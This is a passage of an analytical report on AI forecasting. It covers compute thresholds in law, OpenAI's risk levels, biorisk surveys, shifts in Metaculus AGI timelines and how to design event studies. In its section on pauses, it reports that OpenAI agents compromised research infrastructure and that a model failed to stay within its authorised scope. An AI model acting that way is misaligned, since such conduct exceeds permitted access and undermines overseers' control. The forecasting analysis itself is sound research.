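California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it when its developer improves it. New York has since passed the RAISE Act, which also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. The findings in California's law, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), warn that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks in future, so the legislature didn't consider every model below the threshold safe.

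OpenAI's safety framework uses capability levels instead. A model that reaches "High" in a category such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached either level.

Often a threshold only determines which question people ask, and this needn't bias their forecasts. Researchers forecast the number of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations because a law uses that threshold, and they would have asked about 10<sup>24</sup> if the law had used that instead.

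A threshold can also make one number stand out. Suppose a forecaster's evidence suggests that the largest model of 2028 will take 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, but she has just read about California's law and answers 10<sup>27</sup>. This would be anchoring, because the law sets the point where duties begin and isn't evidence of how large models will become.

The threshold may also change the outcome being forecast. A developer might train a model just below a legal threshold, delay declaring that a model has reached a risk level, or redefine the level. A forecaster who expects this should adjust her forecast, which isn't anchoring.

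### Counting models above a line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each compute threshold. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and two with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. The table shows the paper's median forecasts. The last row covers models trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest model.

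| Definition | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup>, total by end of year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup>, total by end of year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

All three rows come from the same assumptions about AI progress. Someone who saw only the first row would expect regulators to face a flood of models, while someone who saw only the last would expect a steady workload. The choice of threshold can therefore greatly affect how fast AI seems to be advancing, even when no forecast is biased.

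The legal thresholds are unlikely to have anchored these forecasts. Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing power used for AI, then allocated part of it to training and divided that part among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023. They could then count the models above any threshold. Anchoring could only have entered through their assumptions, some of which were subjective. For example, they had two estimates of annual growth in computing power, 3.4-fold from a detailed analysis and 6.3-fold from past data. They weighted the lower estimate three times as heavily, which gave about 4.1-fold.

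They also checked the model against the counts for 2020–2023, and every count fell within its 90% range. This was an easy test, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. The 90% range for the number of AI models above 10<sup>25</sup> in 2028 is wide, from 103 to 306.

Kumar and Manning's model leaves out any effect of the law on developers. They point out that the rules might make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, in which case the forecasts would be too high. Their database also omits less notable models, which would make the forecasts too low.

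### A test for clustering

If developers were avoiding the European law, we would expect unusually many models just below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes just below a tax threshold, but no one appears to have published a test for it in AI models.

If 40 models took between 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about four of them should fall between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>. Nine or more would fall there by chance about 2% of the time. However, outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute, and errors of a factor of two would scatter models clustered just below 10<sup>25</sup> to both sides of it. Figures from developers would be more precise, but a developer might understate its compute instead of reducing it. A researcher could check for this by comparing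 disclosed figures with independent estimates.

It would also help to compare models from before and after August 2025, when the European duties began, and to look separately at models not available in Europe. Any clustering would probably be among smaller developers, because a company competing to build the best model can't stay below a threshold that 30 models had already crossed by April 2025. Staying below the threshold also offers limited protection, because the Commission can designate a smaller model anyway.

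Clustering in forecasts would be harder to interpret, since many people might answer 10<sup>26</sup> because it is a round number or because they expect developers to stop there. One solution is to tell a random half of forecasters about the European threshold and the other half about the Californian one, then ask both groups about the largest model that will be available only in China in 2028. Neither law would apply to that model, so its developer would have no reason to stay below either threshold. If the two medians were 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>, they would differ by 0.3 orders of magnitude. The thresholds differ by one order of magnitude, so the anchoring index would be 0.3. Some of that effect could still reflect learning if forecasters thought lawmakers had chosen the threshold with the largest models in mind.

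### Predicting OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest's survey of mostly junior AI professionals also included questions about OpenAI's risk levels. Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would report higher levels by the end of 2025 than it had for its o1-preview model. The levels describe a model before OpenAI adds safeguards. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Type of risk | Change in level | Median probability | Outcome |
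|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |

On the three questions whose outcomes are known, the median forecasts were about as accurate as saying 50% every time. Three outcomes at one company in one year are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

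Forecasters did worst on CBRN risks. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help to create a threat. Many argued that AI wouldn't develop truly novel threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right. But they also doubted that AI would give novices much help, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have done.

Some forecasters expected OpenAI to under-report its risk levels, much as they expected laboratories to withhold high hacking scores. Their answers are therefore hard to interpret as forecasts of capability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a model will reach the high level, and a 50% chance that OpenAI will report it in time if one does. Her answer should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. A reader might think she expects slow progress when she mainly distrusts OpenAI. Survey organisers could avoid this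 by asking for the two probabilities separately.

Epoch AI thinks respondents overestimated OpenAI's incentive to under-report, but thinks this explains only a small part of the CBRN error because the same argument applied to every category. But the incentive may have differed between categories. Under the framework at the time, a high level required safeguards before release and a medium level did not, so OpenAI had more reason to avoid reporting a rise to high. Forecasters did give lower probabilities to the two rises to high than to the two rises to medium, although they may have thought high was harder to reach.

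OpenAI then changed the thresholds during the forecast period. In April 2025, it adopted a new version of its framework with three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. By then, its Deep Research system had reached medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model had reached medium for autonomy, so those two questions already had answers. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because the new framework tracked that risk differently, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. A forecast of 30% would go unscored under the first ruling and be too low under the second, even though AI's capabilities were the same.

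A copy of the question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), at one point had a median of 40% from nine forecasters. In July 2026, more than six months after the deadline, Metaculus still listed the question as unresolved, at 10%. That figure is probably weak evidence about AI, since it may reflect doubt about the resolution or old forecasts that nobody updated.

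When OpenAI released Deep Research, shortly after AI Digest's survey closed, it also gave a rough timeline. It reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and would probably cross the high threshold soon. Forecasters had good reason to give this a lot of weight, even if they distrusted OpenAI's other dates, because OpenAI had the test results and would decide when to declare the threshold crossed.

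### Biological risk if AI reaches a threshold

Forecasters can also say in advance how much reaching a threshold would change their forecasts. In a 2025 study reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated it again for each of several capability levels, supposing that AI had reached that level in early 2026.

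The median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they were asked to suppose that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about problems in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

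The two risk estimates are consistent with thinking the threshold was far off. If p is the chance of AI reaching it by early 2026 and r is the risk if AI does not, a forecaster with the experts' median answers should satisfy

$$0.3\% = 1.5\%\,p + r\,(1-p)$$

Since r can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. If r were 0.25%, p would be only 4%. Once o3 matched the virologists, such a forecaster should have moved her estimate most of the way to 1.5%, unless she also changed her mind about what the test measured.

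A later survey suggests that forecasters may not have made that move. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 reached the threshold. The respondents' median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. These were not necessarily the same people as before, and some may not have heard about o3's result. The earlier question may also have exaggerated the threshold's importance by asking respondents to focus on it. Or people may have sensibly lost confidence in the test as a sign of danger when AI passed it years early and no epidemic followed.

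Parry and colleagues also recorded how forecasters responded to a real result. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus, some with the internet alone and others with AI models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

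Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The small change seems reasonable because the results concerned novices' laboratory skills, which are only one part of the risk.

Their forecasts of the trial itself changed far more. They now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are close to the 5.2% they had just seen, although AI models were improving quickly. The forecasters might have anchored on that result, but a careful trial is also much better evidence than their earlier guesses. Their forecasts also became more alike, perhaps because of the trial or because they saw each other's answers.

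Respondents also considered hypothetical results for a repeat of the trial. Their median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI. Seeing a series of rising success rates may itself encourage rising answers, because respondents can guess that the researchers expect the number to matter. Showing each person only one success rate, chosen at random, would remove that cue.

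An author's estimate can similarly anchor reviewers who see it first. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that AI help for people with science degrees might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians. If they read the author's figures before choosing their own, the agreement could reflect good arguments, anchoring or both.

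### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The LEAP panel's 2026 risk forecasts depend on broad scenarios instead of a single test. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years:

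| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A laboratory's timeline could raise a panelist's estimate of overall risk without changing either of her conditional forecasts. Suppose she accepts the figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, considers only these two scenarios. If an announcement raises the probability she gives to rapid progress from 20% to 40%, her estimate of overall risk rises from 3.6% to 5.2%.

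The gap between the columns also depends on how respondents compare the scenarios. A respondent who answers for both may exaggerate the difference to be consistent with her view that faster progress is riskier. Randomly assigning each respondent to one scenario would show how much of the gap remains without that comparison.

LEAP also asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited thresholds. They took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. They also saw August 2026, when the European Commission's enforcement powers under Article 93 of the AI Act were due to take effect, as the earliest plausible trigger.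 The Commission could not use those powers before then, but the date doesn't show that it will use them soon afterwards.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order didn't count as the milestone in the survey question, because Anthropic had already released the models. A panelist could therefore have correctly predicted that a government would soon intervene and still have given too early a date for the milestone.

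## Do forecasts shift when a source gains or loses credibility?

A forecaster who has relied on a laboratory's dates or a benchmark's scores should reconsider her forecast when she learns that they are more or less reliable than she thought. She might learn this when the laboratory meets or misses a target, someone finds a fault in the benchmark, or a developer changes its plans, for example by pausing training. Any such event that changes her trust in the source is a credibility shock.

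Most events that change a source's credibility also bring news about AI itself, which can change a forecast even if the forecaster's trust in the source stays the same. For instance, when a laboratory misses a target, a forecaster may move her date later because she trusts the laboratory less or because she has learned that the milestone is harder to reach. These two effects are easier to tell apart when they push the forecast in opposite directions. If a benchmark's tests turn out to reject correct answers, models are better than their scores suggested, which is a reason to expect the milestone sooner. But a forecaster who chose an early date because scores were rising fast now has weaker grounds for it. Pauses are especially hard to interpret because a single pause may delay the milestone, show that the developer is willing to stop, and reveal that its latest model is powerful enough to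 be dangerous.

### The 2025 swing

Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode recorded that January. Readings from Metaculus itself, including Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), fill in some of the dates between and after:

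| Date of reading | Median | Middle 50% of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Wiblin describes great excitement in early 2025 about OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed by pessimism in the second half of the year. Many people blamed the pessimism on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August to a disappointed reception. By 9 August, the Metaculus median had already reached July 2032, 27 months later than in February. The total delay was 43 months, so GPT-5 can explain at most the remaining 16 months, unless forecasters reacted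 within two days or had expected the disappointment.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 and the *AI 2027* scenario both came out between the February and August readings, yet the median forecast moved away from 2027. It might have moved further without them, but they weren't the main influence on it.

Some of the delay didn't require anyone to change her mind. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters as a group gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by October 2026. If they spread that chance evenly over the 20 months, about 14 percentage points of it fell in months that had passed by late January 2026. A forecaster who rules out those months has to scale up her other probabilities, so her new median is her old 57th percentile. If the group also spread its probability evenly between the median and the upper quartile, its 57th percentile was in the summer of 2032,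 more than two years after the old median. This probably overstates the effect, because forecasters are likely to have put less probability on the first few months and more on the years just after 2030. But even half the effect would delay the median by more than a year with no loss of trust in anyone.

New users may also have contributed, if they were more sceptical than the early users. The number of people who had answered the question rose from 1,499 in February to 1,741 in August.

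Wiblin gives technical reasons why some people did change their minds. Companies had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks such as organising an event. During 2025 it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had made him expect AGI later, because it removed one route to sudden rapid progress. This explanation fits the timing better than GPT-5 does, since the evidence built up gradually.

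Wiblin's other main reason is the cost of further improvement. He says that more than two thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from giving them longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but there aren't enough chips to give models 100 minutes for ordinary questions. More training was also expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones, might be only a millionth as efficient as the earlier method of training on text.

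Some of these arguments later looked weaker. In a February 2026 addendum to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, Wiblin notes Epoch AI's reply that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. He adds that Ord's estimate relied on limited data from early models. Forecasters who lengthened their timelines because of these arguments may therefore have lengthened them too much, but they were still responding to evidence about AI. Wiblin isn't very confident in his explanation, because companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped working.

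Mood could also have played a part. Wiblin thinks that opinion about AI goes through booms and busts, and that the swing toward calm in late 2025 probably overshot. Individual forecasters' records are consistent with this. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots how the dates given by 14 forecasters and the Metaculus community changed over time. Only one, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The author comments that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. However, a reversal doesn't prove overreaction, since good news can follow bad. These forecasters were also reacting to the same events, so their agreement counts as little more than one observation.

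In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among those who changed their forecasts to later dates. A forecaster can therefore choose a later date because she still trusts a laboratory. If she gives Amodei's date a weight of 0.25 and he makes it two years later, she should make hers six months later. A researcher who ignored the change in Amodei's date would mistake her shift for a sign that he had lost credibility with her.

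### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Most forecasters leave no record of why they changed their dates. Ryan Greenblatt, who later wrote the rebuttal of Anthropic's prediction, however, explained his reasons in detail in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, he lowered those chances to 15% and 45%.

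He had thought it plausible that progress in 2025 would be very fast, with models succeeding at eight-hour software tasks 50% of the time by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before. METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, and he thought the difference might come from a single jump when o3 appeared. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

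Greenblatt then worked through what automating AI research by 2029 would require. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by about the start of 2028. He gave this a 25% chance because the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days. Even then, he thought automating research engineering would probably take substantially more than a year, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months.

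Greenblatt's numbers imply that he changed his mind mainly about the next few years. Before the update, his forecasts implied a 33% chance that AI research would be automated by 2033 if it had not been by the start of 2029 (25 points out of the remaining 75). Afterwards they implied 35% (30 out of 85). Someone who had become more pessimistic about AI progress in general, or had stopped believing optimistic sources, would probably have lowered this figure too. The pattern fits someone who had learned that one fast route was less likely. He also thought the year's fairly fast progress made the long-term trend more trustworthy, which partly offset the bad news.

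Greenblatt learned from OpenAI's behaviour but didn't list its credibility among his reasons. GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better base model than its predecessors, and he took this as evidence that OpenAI expected little benefit from building one. A reader objected that OpenAI may have wanted a model that was cheap to run rather than the most impressive one possible. If so, GPT-5 was better evidence of OpenAI's business plans than of the limits of AI. The objection matters less because Greenblatt considered the whole year's results, not just GPT-5.

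### The return to earlier dates in 2026

On the same day in early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and each company claimed that its model had helped to build itself. Wiblin wrote that month that, after a short period of pessimism, experts were shortening their timelines again and were probably overshooting in the other direction.

The Metaculus median moved 13 months earlier between January and July, then another 23 months earlier by late October, reaching 8 November 2030. It had moved 43 months later and then 36 months earlier, which left it only seven months later than in February 2025. We don't know how stable the median should have been. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, showed fairly steady progress through 2025, but AI's cost or usefulness at work can still surprise forecasters when benchmark scores rise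 steadily.

The median for Metaculus's question about a weaker form of general AI also moved between the same July and October readings, from August 2028 to September 2027. Forecasters therefore seem to have become more optimistic about AI progress in general, not just about one milestone.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. This was a rare case of a laboratory reaching the deadline for a target it had published, so it could have given forecasters a reason to take the company's March 2028 goal more seriously, to the extent that they believed the claim.

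OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the company's own measurements over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Since this counts only successes, AI must have completed fewer than half of all attempted tasks of that length without help.

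This doesn't contradict the claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. An intern also needs help, and an intervention could range from a brief correction to a rescue. But four to eight hours is less than "a few days", and longer tasks probably need more help. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI's other figures don't settle the matter either. Its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power. Press accounts such as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) repeat the company's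 figures, so they don't independently confirm them.

FutureSearch (2026), a company that offers AI tools for research and forecasting, estimated a 43% chance that OpenAI's announcement met a stricter milestone, which requires a system described as "autonomous". The estimate mainly reflects doubt about whether the announcement's wording qualifies. Someone certain that OpenAI had told the truth could still give 43%, so the figure doesn't measure OpenAI's credibility.

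A company's announcement of success is weaker evidence than an independent test because the company might announce success even if it has fallen short. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI has built the intern. She expects OpenAI to announce success with 95% probability if it has, and with 50% probability if it hasn't. After the announcement, she should be 66% confident that the intern exists. If independent testers would confirm a real success 95% of the time and wrongly confirm a failure only 5% of the time, their confirmation should instead make her 95% confident.

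We don't know whether the announcement changed forecasts for March 2028, because nobody seems to have published forecasts of that goal from both before and after 6 September. Other news from around that date would complicate any comparison. AFP reported on 3 September that OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist published a post at about the same time as the intern claim, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A forecaster could have become more confident in OpenAI's ability to reach its goal while also thinking it more likely to delay on purpose.

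### Faults in benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software faults used in AI Digest's survey. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Bad tests make models look worse than they are, and seeing the problems in advance makes them look better. A forecaster who doesn't know which effect is larger should be less certain about what the scores mean, but has no clear reason to choose an earlier or later date.

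The audit also affects how we judge past forecasts. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems had faulty tests. A model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%. AI Digest's forecasters predicted 88% for the end of 2025, but the best score was 80.9%. They may have overestimated the score because they didn't know about the faulty tests, rather than because they expected too much of the models.

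Epoch AI found even more widespread errors in FrontierMath, and the corrected version it published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so these errors could also have made models look worse.

There may be no survey that asked the same people for AI timelines just before and after either finding. Metaculus's median moved earlier during the months when both came out, but so many new models were released in that time that we can't tell whether the faults had any effect. The closest example is from early 2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier and listed METR's revised time-horizon measure among its reasons, along with the progress of new models.

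In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that METR's measure greatly overstates how long a task AI can complete in real research. According to Naam, the task length that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. A forecaster who accepts this has two reasons to choose a later date, because progress on real work is slower than she thought and the trend she relied on is a poor guide to it. If she already distrusted METR's trend, only the data on real work should affect her. Researchers could help separate these two effects by asking forecasters how they use METR's trend before showing them Naam's argument.

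### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI interrupted its training several times in 2026. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the service it used to train models after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

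These decisions probably caused less delay than they seem to have. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. But researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI's figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The shelved release also had a successor within two months. In *AI #196*, a blog post from late November, thezvi mentions that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2.

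A forecaster might have moved her date later because she now expected more pauses, or earlier because she thought a model that escapes its limits must be very capable. The Metaculus median shifted earlier by almost two years between the July and October readings, so the factors pushing forecasts earlier outweighed any effect the pauses had through trust or expected delays. We can't isolate that effect because GPT-6 Astra's release and the research-intern announcement fall within the same three months.

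The effect should also depend on how the milestone is defined. Metaculus requires a general AI system to be publicly announced, and LEAP requires one to be commercially available, so a company that doesn't announce or release its best models could delay both milestones without slowing its research. Surveys could ask separately when a system will exist inside a company and when the public will be able to use it. If a shelved release changed only the second forecast, forecasters would probably be responding to a change in release policy, not to news about capability.

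### How to design an event study

Most events that change a source's credibility come without warning, so it is hard to collect forecasts just before them. Deadlines are an exception because their dates are known in advance. OpenAI published its September 2026 goal almost a year ahead, so researchers could have surveyed forecasters in late August and again a few days after the announcement.

A study should survey the same experts before and after a source's credibility changes. Suppose experts' dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, but the changes in individual experts' dates have a standard deviation of only 2 years. A study that surveyed the same 40 experts twice would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.9 years. If it surveyed 40 experts before and a different 40 afterwards, the average change would have to be about 9.4 years for the same chance of detection.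 The Forecasting Research Institute used matched participants in LEAP and found that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. But those surveys were months apart, which is far too long to study the effect of one announcement.

People also change their forecasts when nothing has happened. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update for early 2026 described their dates in a comment, corrected them after more careful thought, and admitted that the views "aren't that stable on reflection". Researchers could measure this by having some forecasters answer twice during a week without relevant news.

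The study also needs a comparison question that responds to general AI news but not to trust in the source. For OpenAI's announcement, it could ask whether Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that a model has reached one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating machine learning research. FutureSearch put this at about 31% in October 2026. If F is the forecast for OpenAI's goal and C is the comparison forecast, both expressed as probabilities, the estimated effect is

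$$(F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

For example, if F rises from 30% to 42% and C rises from 31% to 36%, the estimate is 7 percentage points. This estimate would be wrong if general news affected the two forecasts differently, so the researchers should check beforehand that the forecasts usually move together. They should also list any models released during the window.

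### METR's report on Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This event is promising to study because an independent organisation supported what companies had already been suggesting, which could have made the companies more credible.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their dates sharply after August, when they had reported that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all of its authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a system so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ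 the best ones without any AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

Their August model had made METR's result look very unlikely. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. A surprise that big should change a forecast a lot. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the pace was 1.3 times and the same share of the speedup was due to AI, AI's effect would be only about 1.2 times, and the August model would have been much less wrong.

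This case meets only some of the requirements for an event study. The same people gave forecasts before and after, but there were few of them and they worked together, so their forecasts weren't independent. People who changed their minds also had more reason to publish an update than people who didn't.

The 86 days between Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, dated 16 August, and the November update are too long to isolate the effect of METR's report. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out in between, and The Random Archivist, in *2027*, a personal blog, quotes the heads of Google and Alphabet talking in October about AI speeding up their own research. By 26 October, before the AI Futures Project published its new dates, Metaculus's median had also shifted to a date nearly two years earlier. Some of Lifland's three-year move might have happened without METR's report. To know how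 much, we would need his forecast from the day before he read it.

There was no comparison question either, and a good one would be hard to find, because if AI is greatly speeding up AI research, almost every AI milestone should come sooner. The best candidates might be forecasts of things that change slowly, such as the number of chip factories in 2028, but much of the other AI news wouldn't affect those forecasts either.

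It is also unclear how much of the response was to METR's credibility and how much to new information. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their progress. He thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Lifland and colleagues' calculations partly support this. They projected a Superhuman AI Researcher for late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's published data on how much of its research AI was doing, and for mid-2028 by extrapolating from the reports of people using AI. Someone who trusted this evidence could have reached a date close to the new one without METR.

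A forecaster may have good reason to discount a company's figures until someone independent has checked them. METR also estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI, which outsiders would have found hard to work out. The forecasters could also have anchored on METR's central estimate, since they built several of their calculations around it. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations, even over a short window.

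An experiment could have isolated the effect of the source if it had started before METR published its report. One group of forecasters would have read that Anthropic estimated its progress to be twice as fast as usual, and another that METR had reached the same estimate. Because the number was the same, any difference between their forecasts would have come from the source. Researchers would have needed the organisations' agreement to make both statements true, or would have had to present them as hypothetical.
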